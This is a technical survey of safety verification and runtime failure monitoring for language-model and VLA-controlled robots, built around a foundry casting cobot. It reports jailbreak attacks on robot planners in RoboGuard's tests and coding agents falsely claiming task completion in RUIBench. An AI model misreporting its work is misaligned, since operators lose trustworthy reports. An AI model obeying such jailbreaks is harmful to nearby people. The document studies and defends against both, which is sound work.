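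0 ≤ v ≤ 0.25, 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.05, v·t + b > 0.15

Here v is the arm's speed in metres per second, t the delay before braking in seconds, and b the braking distance in metres. The solver finds such a case at full speed and maximum delay, when the arm travels 17.5 centimetres. If the engineer raises the trigger distance to 18 centimetres, no values in these ranges fit, which proves that the arm always stops in time as long as the ranges are right.

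A model checker explores every state that a program and its possible surroundings can reach together. Many model checkers also accept computation tree logic (CTL), which can distinguish what will happen from what could happen. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated drone that picks a direction at random on every move. The drone can always still reach its goal, but the claim that it will always eventually reach it is false, and the model checker returns a counterexample, such as a drone that flies north and south forever. A fallback needs a claim about what will happen, because a robot that could always reach a safe state may never go there.

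BehaVerify applies model checking to behaviour trees. The engineer describes the tree, its surroundings and the rules in one file, and the tool translates them for the model checker nuXmv. BehaVerify represents a whole tick as one transition, whereas a direct translation needs one for every node visited. On a benchmark tree with 2,055 nodes, it checked a CTL rule in 2.24 seconds and an LTL rule in about two and a half minutes. With the direct translation, the CTL check took 53 seconds at 263 nodes and exceeded the five-minute limit at 519.

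Those times depend more on the tree's variables than on its size. The benchmark tree has only two variables, a counter and a true-or-false value. Checking a single rule about height took 87 seconds for a drone tree with a little over 30 nodes, operating in a three-dimensional grid.

That drone tree, which Serbinowska and colleagues re-created from a published example, also contained a fault. The casting tree starts from the leftmost child on every tick, but some nodes in the drone tree store which child was running and resume there. If the battery becomes critical while the drone is already responding to a low battery, the tree resumes that response, skips the battery check and does not land. Earlier verification of the original example did not reveal the fault because its rules did not cover the battery.

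A model checker can include a small neural network if the tool first runs the network on every possible input and stores the outputs in a table. Serbinowska and colleagues did this for two networks that steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid, which gives 10,000 rows for each network. Neither network could steer the drone into an obstacle. The network with 100% accuracy on its training data always got the drone to its goal, but the one with 99.95% accuracy could leave it stuck partway. The method needs inputs that are few and whole numbers, so it would not work for the camera images that a VLA takes in.

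### A safe list of steps with an unsafe route

Symbolic plans leave out much of the robot's movement. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must reach a hall without entering a construction area, C. The LTL rule is G ¬goto(C), meaning "never go to C". The plan contains one action, goto(hall), so it passes the check. But the navigation software chooses the route after the check, and the shortest route runs through C.

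GARV expands each action into the routes that the navigation software may take and checks all of them. If every route is safe, it returns a certificate. Otherwise, it returns a route that breaks the safety rule. If the robot can be made to follow a particular route, GARV can also search for the most efficient safe one. Checking only the expected route would have missed a problem in one test case, where the selected route was safe but an equally short one was not. GARV correctly refused the certificate.

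The team designed 28 cases, 12 of which had a hidden hazard, and GARV gave the right verdict on all of them. These results confirm that the method works as designed, but they don't show how often such hazards occur. Another 14 cases used plans from SPINE, a language-model planner, with rules from RoboGuard. Two of the plans passed RoboGuard's check although their routes crossed the forbidden area. Five others produced no verdict because SPINE described an inspection in a format the checker did not accept. A robot that moves whenever no error is found would have carried out those five plans.

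In 90 tests on maps with a hazard deliberately placed on the shortest route, GARV found a safe route in 72 and established that none existed within the length limit in the other 18. Deleting the forbidden area from the map and searching again worked just as well in all 90. GARV is needed for rules that depend on what the robot has already done, such as "enter only after visiting the checkpoint". All these tests ran offline, without a moving robot.

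The casting plan has the same weakness. "Carry to above the tray" specifies only the destination, so the path there may pass over the worker's end of the bench. The contract can specify the permitted path, which the motion planner must then follow.

### Checking while the model is still reasoning

Rejecting a plan is slow if the model has to start again. Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan during that reasoning. At words such as "wait" or "alternatively", the software pauses the model and has it write down its plan so far. A standard PDDL validator classifies this plan as unsafe, safe but incomplete, or valid. The software lets the model continue if the plan is incomplete, and stops it if the plan is valid. If the plan is unsafe, the software gives the model the failed step and the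 reason it failed. After the same error three times in a row, it prompts the model to try a new approach.

Without these interventions, the models revised unsafe intermediate plans less than 37% of the time. They also discarded good plans. In a set of lift-scheduling problems, the largest model had already reached a valid plan in 84.4% of its failures. These results are evidence against letting a model check its own work. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked for a critique.

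On 500 planning problems, SafeInferCom, which checks during the model's reasoning, raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 82.8% to 93.2%, with almost no change in average time. Checking only finished plans, with up to three attempts, reached 92.6%, and combining the two methods reached 98.4%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, checking finished plans did better (83.2%) than checking during the reasoning (78.2%), so the earlier check works best when added to a check of the finished plan.

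Fast Downward, a conventional search planner, solved all 500 tasks. Where a complete PDDL model exists, using a search planner may be simpler than correcting a language model. Xu and colleagues answer that some settings have a validator but no ready-made planner. In one such setting, a simulated household, their combined method raised the larger model's success rate from 34% to 61%, leaving 39% of tasks without a valid plan.

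### Deciding whether to accept the command

A valid plan can still carry out a dangerous request. SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) present in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, therefore begins with the command. It has six stages:

1. A language model lists the hazards. It considers the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person served, and at each level looks for physical, psychological and operational hazards and for harmful consequences. It also lists missing information.
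2. The software matches each hazard to a hand-written template containing the conditions that would prevent it.
3. Fixed rules authorize, defer or reject the command.
4. For an authorized command, the software combines the templates into a contract of invariants, preconditions and abort conditions, and a planner writes a plan to fit it.
5. A checker replays the plan state by state, with the SMT solver Z3 enforcing the constraints. If repeated repairs fail, it rejects the command.
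6. During the run, a monitor checks preconditions before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions at both points. It halts the robot at the first violation.

Stage 3 rejects a command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It defers if it is unknown whether a severe hazard can be prevented, if a hazard has no template, if critical information is missing, or if the language model's assessment of a critical hazard is uncertain. It authorizes all other commands. When it defers, it prompts the user for the missing fact, or for a new template if the library lacks one.

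The stage 6 monitor would not suit the casting cell without changes. It runs no checks during an action, and someone's hand can enter the cell while the arm is lowering. Its only fallback is also to halt the robot, but the right fallback during lowering is to raise the arm.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 household-type commands and compared the results with four other systems:

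| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate also ran on GPT-4o, so its gain over GPT-4o alone comes from the structure around the model. It accepted 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones, though zero in 100 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate was weak on the ambiguous commands (last column), deciding most of them without asking a question, while GPT-4o alone asked about nearly all of them.

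The team built the benchmark, and its ambiguous commands suit SafeGate, which, unlike SELP and RoboGuard, can defer. In 30 simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard blocked two. But all 30 were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. The results on a real robot are qualitative, with no counts of correct or incorrect decisions, so the evidence for stages 4 to 6 is much weaker than for the gate.

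RoboGuard's own published results look very different. Ravichandran and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, to try to make a wheeled robot's planner plan harmful actions, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a person. RoboGuard cut the attack success rate from 92.3% to 2.3% in simulation, and from 35 out of 35 to none on the real robot. It blocked none of the ten safe tasks.

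Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. RoboGuard had three general rules (respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas), and the attacks called for actions that clearly break them. Many of SafeGate's cases contain no forbidden action. For example, "Bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" is risky because nobody has said what is in the bottle, and RoboGuard has no rule about missing information and no way to request it.

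SELP's 26% is easier to explain, because Wu and colleagues define a safe plan as one that obeys the user's command and its constraints. A plan that faithfully carries out a dangerous command therefore counts as safe. By that measure, SELP beat earlier planners by 10.8% on drone navigation and 20.4% on robot manipulation. Its check can still be useful if a separate check rejects dangerous commands first.

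### How a missing fact passes every check

Suppose the worker asks the cobot to bring the next casting to the trimming end of the bench. The engineer has foreseen the danger and written a rule:

G ¬(hot(c) ∧ at(c, trimming_end))

In words, a hot casting is never at the trimming end. The initial state lists the casting, the machine and the bench, but it has no entry for hot(c) because nobody has connected a temperature sensor. PDDL planners normally treat any fact missing from the initial state as false. The plan opens the door, grasps the casting and sets it down in front of the worker. Every precondition holds in the replay, and so does the rule, because the casting is not hot in the model. An SMT solver finds no counterexample, and a model checker can explore every reachable state without finding a hot casting. The proof is correct for the model, but the robot would still put metal at 300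 °C in front of the worker.

Rewording the rule to require cooled(c) before a casting may be at the trimming end makes the plan fail the check, because that fact is missing. But this only works because someone thought of temperature, and no rule can check for it if the model doesn't include it.

In *SafeInferCom*, Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover omissions in the symbolic model or failures of perception and execution. Das and colleagues warn that a missing connection or an outdated map can invalidate a GARV certificate. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that RoboGuard needs an accurate model of the scene.

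Proponents still favor checking because engineers can inspect and correct a written model. Once an engineer has added cooled(c) and the rule that requires it, every later plan must satisfy that rule, whichever language model generated the plan. Some designs also reduce the number of missing facts. RoboGuard rewrites its formulas as the robot explores. In one trial, it started without a rule about people because the map contained no people, then added a rule when the robot detected a person. SafeGate uses a language model to look for hazards and unknowns that the engineers left out, and a model trained on text about foundries may well flag that the casting's temperature is unknown.

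This works well for gaps that someone or something notices, but less well for the rest. SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28.3% of ambiguous commands, which suggests that a language model's questions are not yet a dependable way to find those gaps. Even a complete model describes the bench as it was when planning began, so before the gripper opens, a temperature probe still has to confirm that the casting has cooled, and the scanner has to confirm that the worker's hands are clear.

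## Confirming each step during execution

A plan that passes every check still assumes that the gripper will hold the casting and that the tray will stay empty. The robot has to find out at each step whether this is true, so its software runs the same loop for every step:

1. Sense: take new readings from the sensors named in the step contract.
2. Test the preconditions against those readings.
3. Dispatch the action, which means sending the command that starts the skill.
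4. Watch the invariants while the skill runs, and end it if an abort condition occurs.
5. Confirm the effects from measurements once the skill has ended.
6. Update what is known, and remove anything the robot can no longer be sure of.

For example, after the release step, the software records the gripper as empty only when the wrist sensor measures no load and the tray still carries the casting's weight.

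*FRAMES* (2026), a monitoring system for humanoid robots, runs a loop of this kind. About once a second, a model judges progress by comparing three camera views with the same views from the start of the skill. The software accepts a success only after the skill has ended and the model has confirmed the final state. Checking once a second is frequent enough to notice a dropped box, but an arm moving at 0.25 metres a second travels 25 centimetres between checks, so conditions involving people need a faster sensor.

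Confirming the effect of each step can also save work. The surgical robot in *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) lifts fragments of tissue and cuts them free. The robot skips the cut if a fragment comes off during the lift, and cuts again if a strand is still attached after a cut.

### Why a skill's own report is not evidence

Many robot skills report success when their program reaches its last line or the joint readings look normal. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) examined such reports in a simulation where a two-armed robot passed a cube between its hands or inserted a peg into a socket, with varying object positions and friction. A simple check of the robot's joint data flagged attempts as successes. Of 500 flagged attempts at each task, 47.6% of the cube transfers and 31.8% of the insertions had failed.

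Those rates come from deliberate disturbances and a crude check, so they don't predict the rates in a factory. The comparison between sensors is more useful. A detector that used joint speeds caught 65% of the false successes in the insertions, while one that used a camera image of the final state caught 94%. Bedi considers even the 65% optimistic, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the speed differences that revealed false successes were tiny.

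More data does not help if the check reads the wrong quantity. Success checkers in simulated benchmarks can read the exact position of every object. Yet in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 40 defects that let these checkers accept unfinished tasks. One checker recorded a success as soon as the software sent the gripper an "open" command, while the fingers still held the object 21 centimetres above its stand. The repaired checker measures the force between the fingers and the object. It also requires success to last one second, so a toppling stack of blocks no longer counts as stacked. Both repairs would suit a real robot with the right sensors.

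Language models make the same mistake even with better evidence. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents control simulated robot arms in 30 tasks. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%. A separate judge model, given only the last pictures the agents had seen, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had made most of these claims without looking again, which is a good reason to build the final check into the loop instead of leaving it to the planner.

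### Testing preconditions without measuring

*SAGE*, the planning system that repeats the precondition test before each action, uses a less demanding method. It keeps a short list of facts, such as what the robot is holding and which doors it has opened, and updates the list from each action's expected effects. If a cup slips out of the gripper unnoticed, the list still shows the robot holding it, so the next "place" action passes the test.

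Even so, the test blocked 206 invalid actions on 38 simulated household tasks across four language models. A typical one was trying to pick up an object before finding it. The share of steps the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner that wrote its whole plan at once, without checks. Three planners with more built-in structure gained 1.6 to 8.1 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant.

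On a separate benchmark of 305 tasks, the test removed redundant steps but did not help the plans reach the right goal. A plan to fetch the wrong cup, for example, can consist entirely of valid steps. The test takes about 0.008 milliseconds per plan, so there is little reason to leave it out, but it can't replace measurements.

### Verified, refuted or undecided

When a sensor can't detect whether a condition holds, for example after the arm has put something down outside the camera's view, neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer. The check can instead return a third answer, "undecided". *Seeing is Believing* (2025) includes this option in the planner's vocabulary, with a separate term for not knowing whether a container is empty.

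Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, allow three answers when checking the actions of a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a base on the Moon. Their software checks a grasp by how far the jaws have closed, whether the arm has risen at least 5 centimetres and how the camera image moves. It never uses the controller's signal that a movement is complete. If the evidence for an effect is inconclusive, the software marks that fact as undecided, even if that fact was established before the action.

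The rules left about 22% of the judgements on placing an item undecided, and about 32% of those on picking one up. In return, only 0.26% of the firm judgements disagreed with the simulator's true state. An undecided judgement may delay the robot while it looks again, but a wrong "yes" can lead directly to an action the robot cannot undo.

### Acting on assumptions when a mistake can be undone

The robot now needs a rule for what to do when a precondition is undecided. Checking everything first is safe but slow, while acting on assumptions is fast but sometimes ruins equipment. Huang and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University, combine the two in a method called asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR). Write κ(p) for what the robot knows about a fact p, which may be true, false or undecided. An action a may then start under these conditions:

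- reversible a: κ(p) is not false for any precondition p
- irreversible a: κ(p) is true for every precondition p

The rover may try to pick up a part from the shelf listed in the inventory, because finding the shelf empty would only waste some time. If the attempt fails, the software requires a measurement before the robot can rely on the same guess again. Before an irreversible action, the software searches for the least demanding set of measurements that would settle every undecided precondition before any deadlines pass. If no such set exists, the robot stops in what the team calls a certified hold, which identifies the blocked action.

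### The soundness theorem

The main theorem concerns irreversible actions. Under three assumptions, every one of them starts with all its preconditions true, whatever the planner proposes and however many errors the inventory contains. The assumptions are:

1. The facts that the engineers supply as trusted are true at the start.
2. An action changes only the facts listed among its effects. Facts that can change by themselves, such as the position of a breaker, are on a separate list. The software reads these again before every action, and none of them changes between that reading and the start of the action.
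3. Sensor readings and firm judgements ("verified" or "refuted") are correct. Any number of judgements may be undecided.

The proof follows the robot's knowledge from one step to the next. This knowledge contains no false facts at the start, by the first assumption. A new reading or firm judgement adds only a true value, by the third assumption, and an undecided judgement removes a value without adding one. Everything else the robot knows stays true, by the second assumption. Its knowledge therefore never contains a false fact. An irreversible action can start only when all its preconditions are recorded as true, so they are true when it starts. The planner and the inventory cannot write to this knowledge, so their errors don't affect the result.

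The second assumption would fail in the casting cell, because a hand can reach the tray after the scanner takes its reading and before the gripper opens. AKR also assumes that trying a reversible action under a false precondition leaves everything as it was, which isn't true of an arm that swings hot metal towards someone. At a shared bench, the software therefore has to measure conditions involving people before every movement, reversible or not, and keep measuring them while the arm moves.

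### The power-module repair

A power unit at the lunar base has tripped. The rover resets it, which is reversible, but it trips again within seconds because a module inside has failed. The only spare in storage is unusable. Neighbouring units contain working modules of the right type, but those units are switched on, and removing a module from a live unit permanently damages its connector. The removal is therefore irreversible, and one of its preconditions is approval from Earth.

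Suppose the planner proposes the removal straight away. Approval is still undecided, so the software withholds the action. The only way to settle the question is to send a request, and the time until the reply arrives is

2 × 4.27 + 300 ≈ 308.5 seconds

The first term is the signal's round-trip time, including relays and processing, and the 300 seconds allow for a flight controller's review. While the rover waits, it can remove the failed module from the tripped unit, since that unit has no power and the removal is therefore reversible. If the controller approves, the rover removes a working module from the live unit, installs it in the tripped one and resets the breaker. If the controller refuses, the rover holds and leaves the working module in place.

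The rover also has a deadline, because Earth sets at the Moon's south pole. In one group of three runs, Earth set after 925 seconds, so the rover had to send its request within 925 − 308.5 = 616.5 seconds. In two runs, the rover met that deadline and finished the repair. In the third, the planner didn't propose the request until 723.5 seconds, and the rover went into a certified hold 0.1 seconds later.

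### What the trials found

Huang and colleagues compared AKR with two other rules. One requires every action's preconditions to be known to be true, and the other allows any action whose preconditions are not known to be false. They counted an action as hazardous if it was irreversible and started with a false precondition. The first row of the table comes from 21,000 runs per rule in a sampled world with correct observations and a simple search planner. The other rows come from 27 runs per rule in a physics simulation of the rover, with the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as planner.

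| | AKR | Check everything | Act on assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a hazardous action | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Successful runs (of 27) | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median time relative to the fastest run on the same mission | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| Median mission time | 991 s | 1,098 s | 801 s |
| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

AKR was as safe as checking everything and needed fewer actions, but acting on assumptions still had the shortest median mission time. Much of AKR's extra time came from one delivery mission, where the rover had to read a label before handing over the cargo. Reading the label takes 5.7 seconds but requires an empty gripper, and the rover had already picked up the item. Putting it back, reading the label and picking it up again took about eight minutes. A planner that reads labels before picking things up would avoid most of that delay.

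The third answer mattered in these trials. Acting on assumptions led to a hazardous action in 2,033 trials, some of which had incorrect observations. In 616 of the 2,033, the software had tried to judge the false precondition but reached no conclusion.

None of AKR's 58 runs in the physics simulation (the 27 in the table plus extra tests) contained a hazardous action. The planner proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times, and the team inserted four more such proposals. AKR withheld all 23 actions. Twenty-three cases are too few to establish a low error rate on their own, so the claim depends mostly on the theorem and its assumptions.

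AKR also handled unforeseen faults better. It completed 20 of 21 runs with such faults, while procedures written in advance completed none until engineers revised them. On routine deliveries, though, the written procedures took less than half as long.

Huang and colleagues judge whether an action is hazardous by its intended result, so they count picking and placing as reversible. This definition omits failures that the robot can't undo. The rover dropped items in 10 of 196 pick and place actions, and five AKR runs ended with an item on the ground, where no skill could reach it. Classifying actions by their worst plausible result, as the release of the casting requires, would put more of them under the strict rule.

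### When the observations are wrong

The theorem doesn't cover incorrect readings, so the team added random errors to the trials. AKR took no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 trials in 1,000 at an error rate of 5%, and in 4 in 1,000 at 10%. These rates stay low because a wrong reading is dangerous only if it is used to decide whether a precondition of an irreversible action is met.

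In the physics simulation, 0.72% of readings overall were wrong, well within the range where no hazardous actions occurred. But error rates varied widely, and the reading for whether the rover was holding something was wrong in 3 of 64 cases (4.7%). Engineers should therefore test the specific sensor that each irreversible step depends on. The added errors were also independent of one another, whereas a deep shadow at the lunar pole could cause errors in several cameras at once. The tests did not use a physical rover, so error rates on real hardware are still unknown.

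### What checking costs on a real robot

PREVENT, the safety system for a laboratory robot, ran on real hardware. Veeramani and colleagues report that it made no errors in 60 runs, half of them with a staged hazard. With only 30 hazards tested, its true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten. Without the system, the robot failed in every run with a hazard, either by hitting an obstruction or by handling unsafe labware.

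In tests of different sensor combinations, single sensors missed hazards, while pairs caught more but stopped the robot unnecessarily. The first camera check was 92% to 97% accurate, and most of its errors involved transparent objects or an uncapped vial in the farthest slot. The gas sensor was 88% to 90% accurate, and its readings for isopropanol often stayed below the alarm threshold.

When there was no hazard, the checks added about 8% to the time for a drive, 15% for picking up a rack and 57% for placing one. The team considers this negligible compared with ruining an experiment. An extra 57% would be hard to accept for a cobot that repeats the same movement all day. A fixed sensor that measures without moving the arm, like the scale under the casting tray, would be a better choice there.

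### Ten steps in a row

Checks matter more as tasks get longer. If each of ten steps succeeds 97% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

Now suppose a check catches 90% of failures and the robot retries the step once. The success rate of a single step becomes

0.97 + 0.03 × 0.9 × 0.97 ≈ 0.996

and ten such steps succeed together about 96% of the time. This calculation assumes that steps and retries fail independently, that a failure does no harm, that a retry is possible, and that the check raises no false alarms.

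Independence is doubtful, because the cause of the first failure is often still there. In the lunar trials, a fixed procedure missed a reset button and then repeated the identical press, while the language model changed the rover's parking position or folded the arm away before trying again. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks and retries to their robot agents, and only 2 of 32 corrections rescued a failed grasp. The benefit depends heavily on this number:

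| Chance that a retry works | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check or retry | 97.0% | 74% |
| 2 in 32 | 97.2% | 75% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 85% |
| 97%, as on the first attempt | 99.6% | 96% |

*Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) warns that a false confirmation ends a step too early and can make later steps fail. Some failures are also hard to undo, even when detected. The system in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation* (2026) identified 90% to 100% of failures but could not always recover from a collapsed stack of blocks.

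False alarms are common too. In *LADDER*'s (2026) simulated tasks, a visual checker recognised only 61.8% of completed subgoals, so the robot kept repeating work it had already done. When the checker reported a subgoal as complete, it was wrong 11.4% of the time.

Even if all the assumptions hold, about four in five of the remaining step failures are ones that the check missed. After a missed failure, the robot continues with the next step, and the worker at the bench gets no warning that the casting is not where the software recorded it.

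## Detecting failure in learned skills

A step contract can confirm that the gripper holds the casting after the grasp. In a programmed skill, an engineer can also check each state during the skill. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such states and outputs a series of action chunks, which are short sequences of movement targets. To catch a failure before the skill ends, a monitor has to use those chunks, the camera images or the model's internal values.

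### Signs of trouble

Many VLAs build each chunk from random noise, so the same images can produce different chunks. If a monitor has the model generate ten chunks and they all differ, the skill is probably about to go wrong. But a wide spread isn't always bad. With two castings within reach, five chunks may go left and five right, and either would work. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore measure entropy instead of distance. For each moment in the chunk, they sort the gripper's predicted positions into bins and estimate

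E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of samples in bin i. Five chunks to the left and five to the right give an entropy of 0.69, however far apart the castings are. Ten chunks in ten different bins give 2.30.

Generating extra chunks slows the robot down. According to *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for VLAs, producing ten chunks instead of one takes the model π0 1.52 times as long and the related model π0-FAST 2.21 times as long. A test that needs less computation compares successive chunks where they overlap. A VLA usually carries out only part of a chunk before planning again, so the unused end of one chunk covers the same moments as the start of the next. Sentinel, a monitor from 2024, introduced this comparison but needed many samples of each chunk. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares only the chunks the robot has already computed. It scales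 the difference by the speed of the movement, because a one-centimetre disagreement matters more during slow, precise work.

Unfamiliar observations are another warning. The monitor compares the model's internal features, the numbers it computes from the current images, with the features from its training data. Seligmann and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

f is the current list of features, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they normally vary together. A small change in a feature that hardly varies therefore increases the distance a lot. The weakness is that the distance can also increase when a scene is unfamiliar but harmless. For example, a new pair of gloves at the far end of the bench can increase it even though the arm places the casting correctly.

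A monitor can also learn from past failures. SAFE does this with a small classifier that turns the VLA's internal features into a failure score.

Finally, a vision-language model can judge progress from video. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model for this. It took 2.3 seconds per judgement, which is too slow for an arm working near people. The paper's own feature classifier took a thousandth of a second and was more accurate.

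Video can, however, help detect a robot that smoothly performs the wrong task. A VLA that carries a hot casting to the wrong end of the bench may show no disagreement, and its inputs may look familiar. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss such confident failures, including a robot that ignores its instruction. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model for this case. They paired half of their recordings of successful runs with a similar but wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot lifting a red one. The model judged about 90% of simulated recordings correctly, but only 74% of real ones, even after some retraining.

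### Learning from failed runs

SAFE takes the features from the VLA's last layer, just before the model turns them into movements. In its simpler version, a small network converts the features at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total. Training pushes the score up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones. Developers only have to label each run as a success or a failure. The detector adds less than a millisecond per decision.

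In simulation, π0-FAST's features moved into the same region when it failed at different tasks, which suggested that a detector might recognise failure in a task it had never encountered. The developers measured how often SAFE gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%. On unseen tasks in simulation, SAFE averaged 78%, against 74% for the best rival method. For a test on a real arm, they collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. SAFE reached 87% on the tasks it had trained on but only 64% on the other three. The features of failed and successful runs also separated less cleanly on the real robot, perhaps because the tasks were more varied.

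Park and colleagues identify a flaw in SAFE's training. If the arm grasps a casting well and then drops it beside the tray, SAFE treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, compares only the highest score in each run:

loss = max(0, m − peak of failed run + peak of successful run)

The loss falls to zero once the failed run's peak score exceeds the successful run's by the margin m, wherever in the run that peak occurs. A second term finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and trains the detector to give a higher average score after that rise than before it. The detector thus learns roughly when the failure began, although nobody labelled the moment.

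On a real arm running the VLA π0.5, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 91% on unseen cube tasks and 97% on unseen kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for SAFE. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs not flagged. On unseen tasks in the simulated benchmark VLABench, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was only 71%, so good results on one set of unseen tasks do not guarantee good results on another.

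Balanced accuracy also combines missed failures and false alarms into one score, although the difference between them matters in a factory. A monitor that detects 87% of failures with 5% false alarms scores 91%, as does one that detects 97% with 15% false alarms. Park and colleagues averaged their results over thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 15% to 25% of successful runs, which is a high rate for a machine that repeats one job all day.

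### Working without failed runs

Collecting examples of failure can damage the robot, and no set of examples covers every way to fail. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, needs only successful runs. It combines the entropy of the sampled actions with a test for unfamiliar observations. The test uses a small network trained on features from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The small network's error is low on those features and high on features it has not encountered, so the error measures unfamiliarity.

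FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high. In the gloves example, the scene is unfamiliar but the sampled actions still agree, so FIPER raises no alarm. Requiring both warnings, it caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. With the same type of threshold, accepting either warning caught 98% of failures but raised false alarms in 82% of successful runs. These are averages over three simulated and two real tasks, with models trained for a single task, so they may not hold for VLAs.

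VLA-FAIL also needs no failed runs, but it raises an alarm if either of its two signals crosses its threshold. Seligmann and colleagues found that disagreement between chunks picked up jerky, erratic motion, while unfamiliar features picked up robots that kept repeating the same failed attempt. The monitor added 1 to 3 milliseconds to a computation of 77 to 136 milliseconds. Its average precision, the share of alarms that are real averaged over all detection rates, ranged from 0.63 to 0.96 across six real tasks with π0.5, and from 0.86 to 1.00 with a smaller VLA.

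### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold. Conformal calibration sets it from successful runs and bounds the false alarm rate. Suppose an engineer records 19 successful runs of the casting task and uses the highest score from any of them as the threshold. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 runs. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

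In general, for n successful runs and an allowed false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and FIPER can also use thresholds that change over the course of a run, because scores often rise even when all goes well. The reasoning is the same, with the whole curve of scores taking the place of the peak.

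With only ten runs, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues used ten runs for each real task and averaged their results over allowed rates of 1% to 10%, but ten runs are too few to guarantee most of those rates. The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a worse threshold.

The bound does not cover missed detections, because no failed run enters the calculation. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it perfectly.

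The other condition is that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and published tests often violate it. FIPER's false-alarm rate was 16%, though its threshold should have allowed at most 10%. Its tests included altered objects and positions absent from the calibration runs, and FIPER used the same runs for training and calibration, although the proof requires separate runs. SAFE calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, and its false alarms exceeded the bound on three of five benchmarks.

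In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions more severely, with clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are real. On a real arm running π0, SAFE scored 0.41, which means that it missed many failures or raised many false alarms. A monitor that always predicts failure would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed, though it would be useless in a factory.

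Their remedy, SAFECAST, adds runs with altered scenes and instructions to both training and calibration. It raised the score to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. For the casting cell, this means using different gloves, lamps and castings in the calibration runs, and recalibrating after any change those runs did not cover.

### What 36 alarms a day do to an operator

Suppose the casting cell completes 500 runs a day and the learned skill fails in 3% of them. The monitor detects 80% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of good runs:

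- 15 failures × 0.80 = 12 true alarms, with 3 failures missed
- 485 good runs × 0.05 ≈ 24 false alarms

Good runs outnumber failures by 32 to 1, so two out of three alarms are false even though the monitor raises no alarm in 95% of good runs. This effect doesn't show up in laboratory tests because failures are more common there. The robots in Park and colleagues' real-world tests failed in more than a third of their runs. At that failure rate, about 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

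Applying FIPER's published rates to the casting cell gives a less favourable result. This result is only illustrative, because a cell with steady conditions should have fewer false alarms than FIPER's deliberately altered test scenes.

| Monitor | Failures detected (of 15) | False alarms (in 485 good runs) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| FIPER, threshold designed to limit false alarms | 11 | 78 | 12% |
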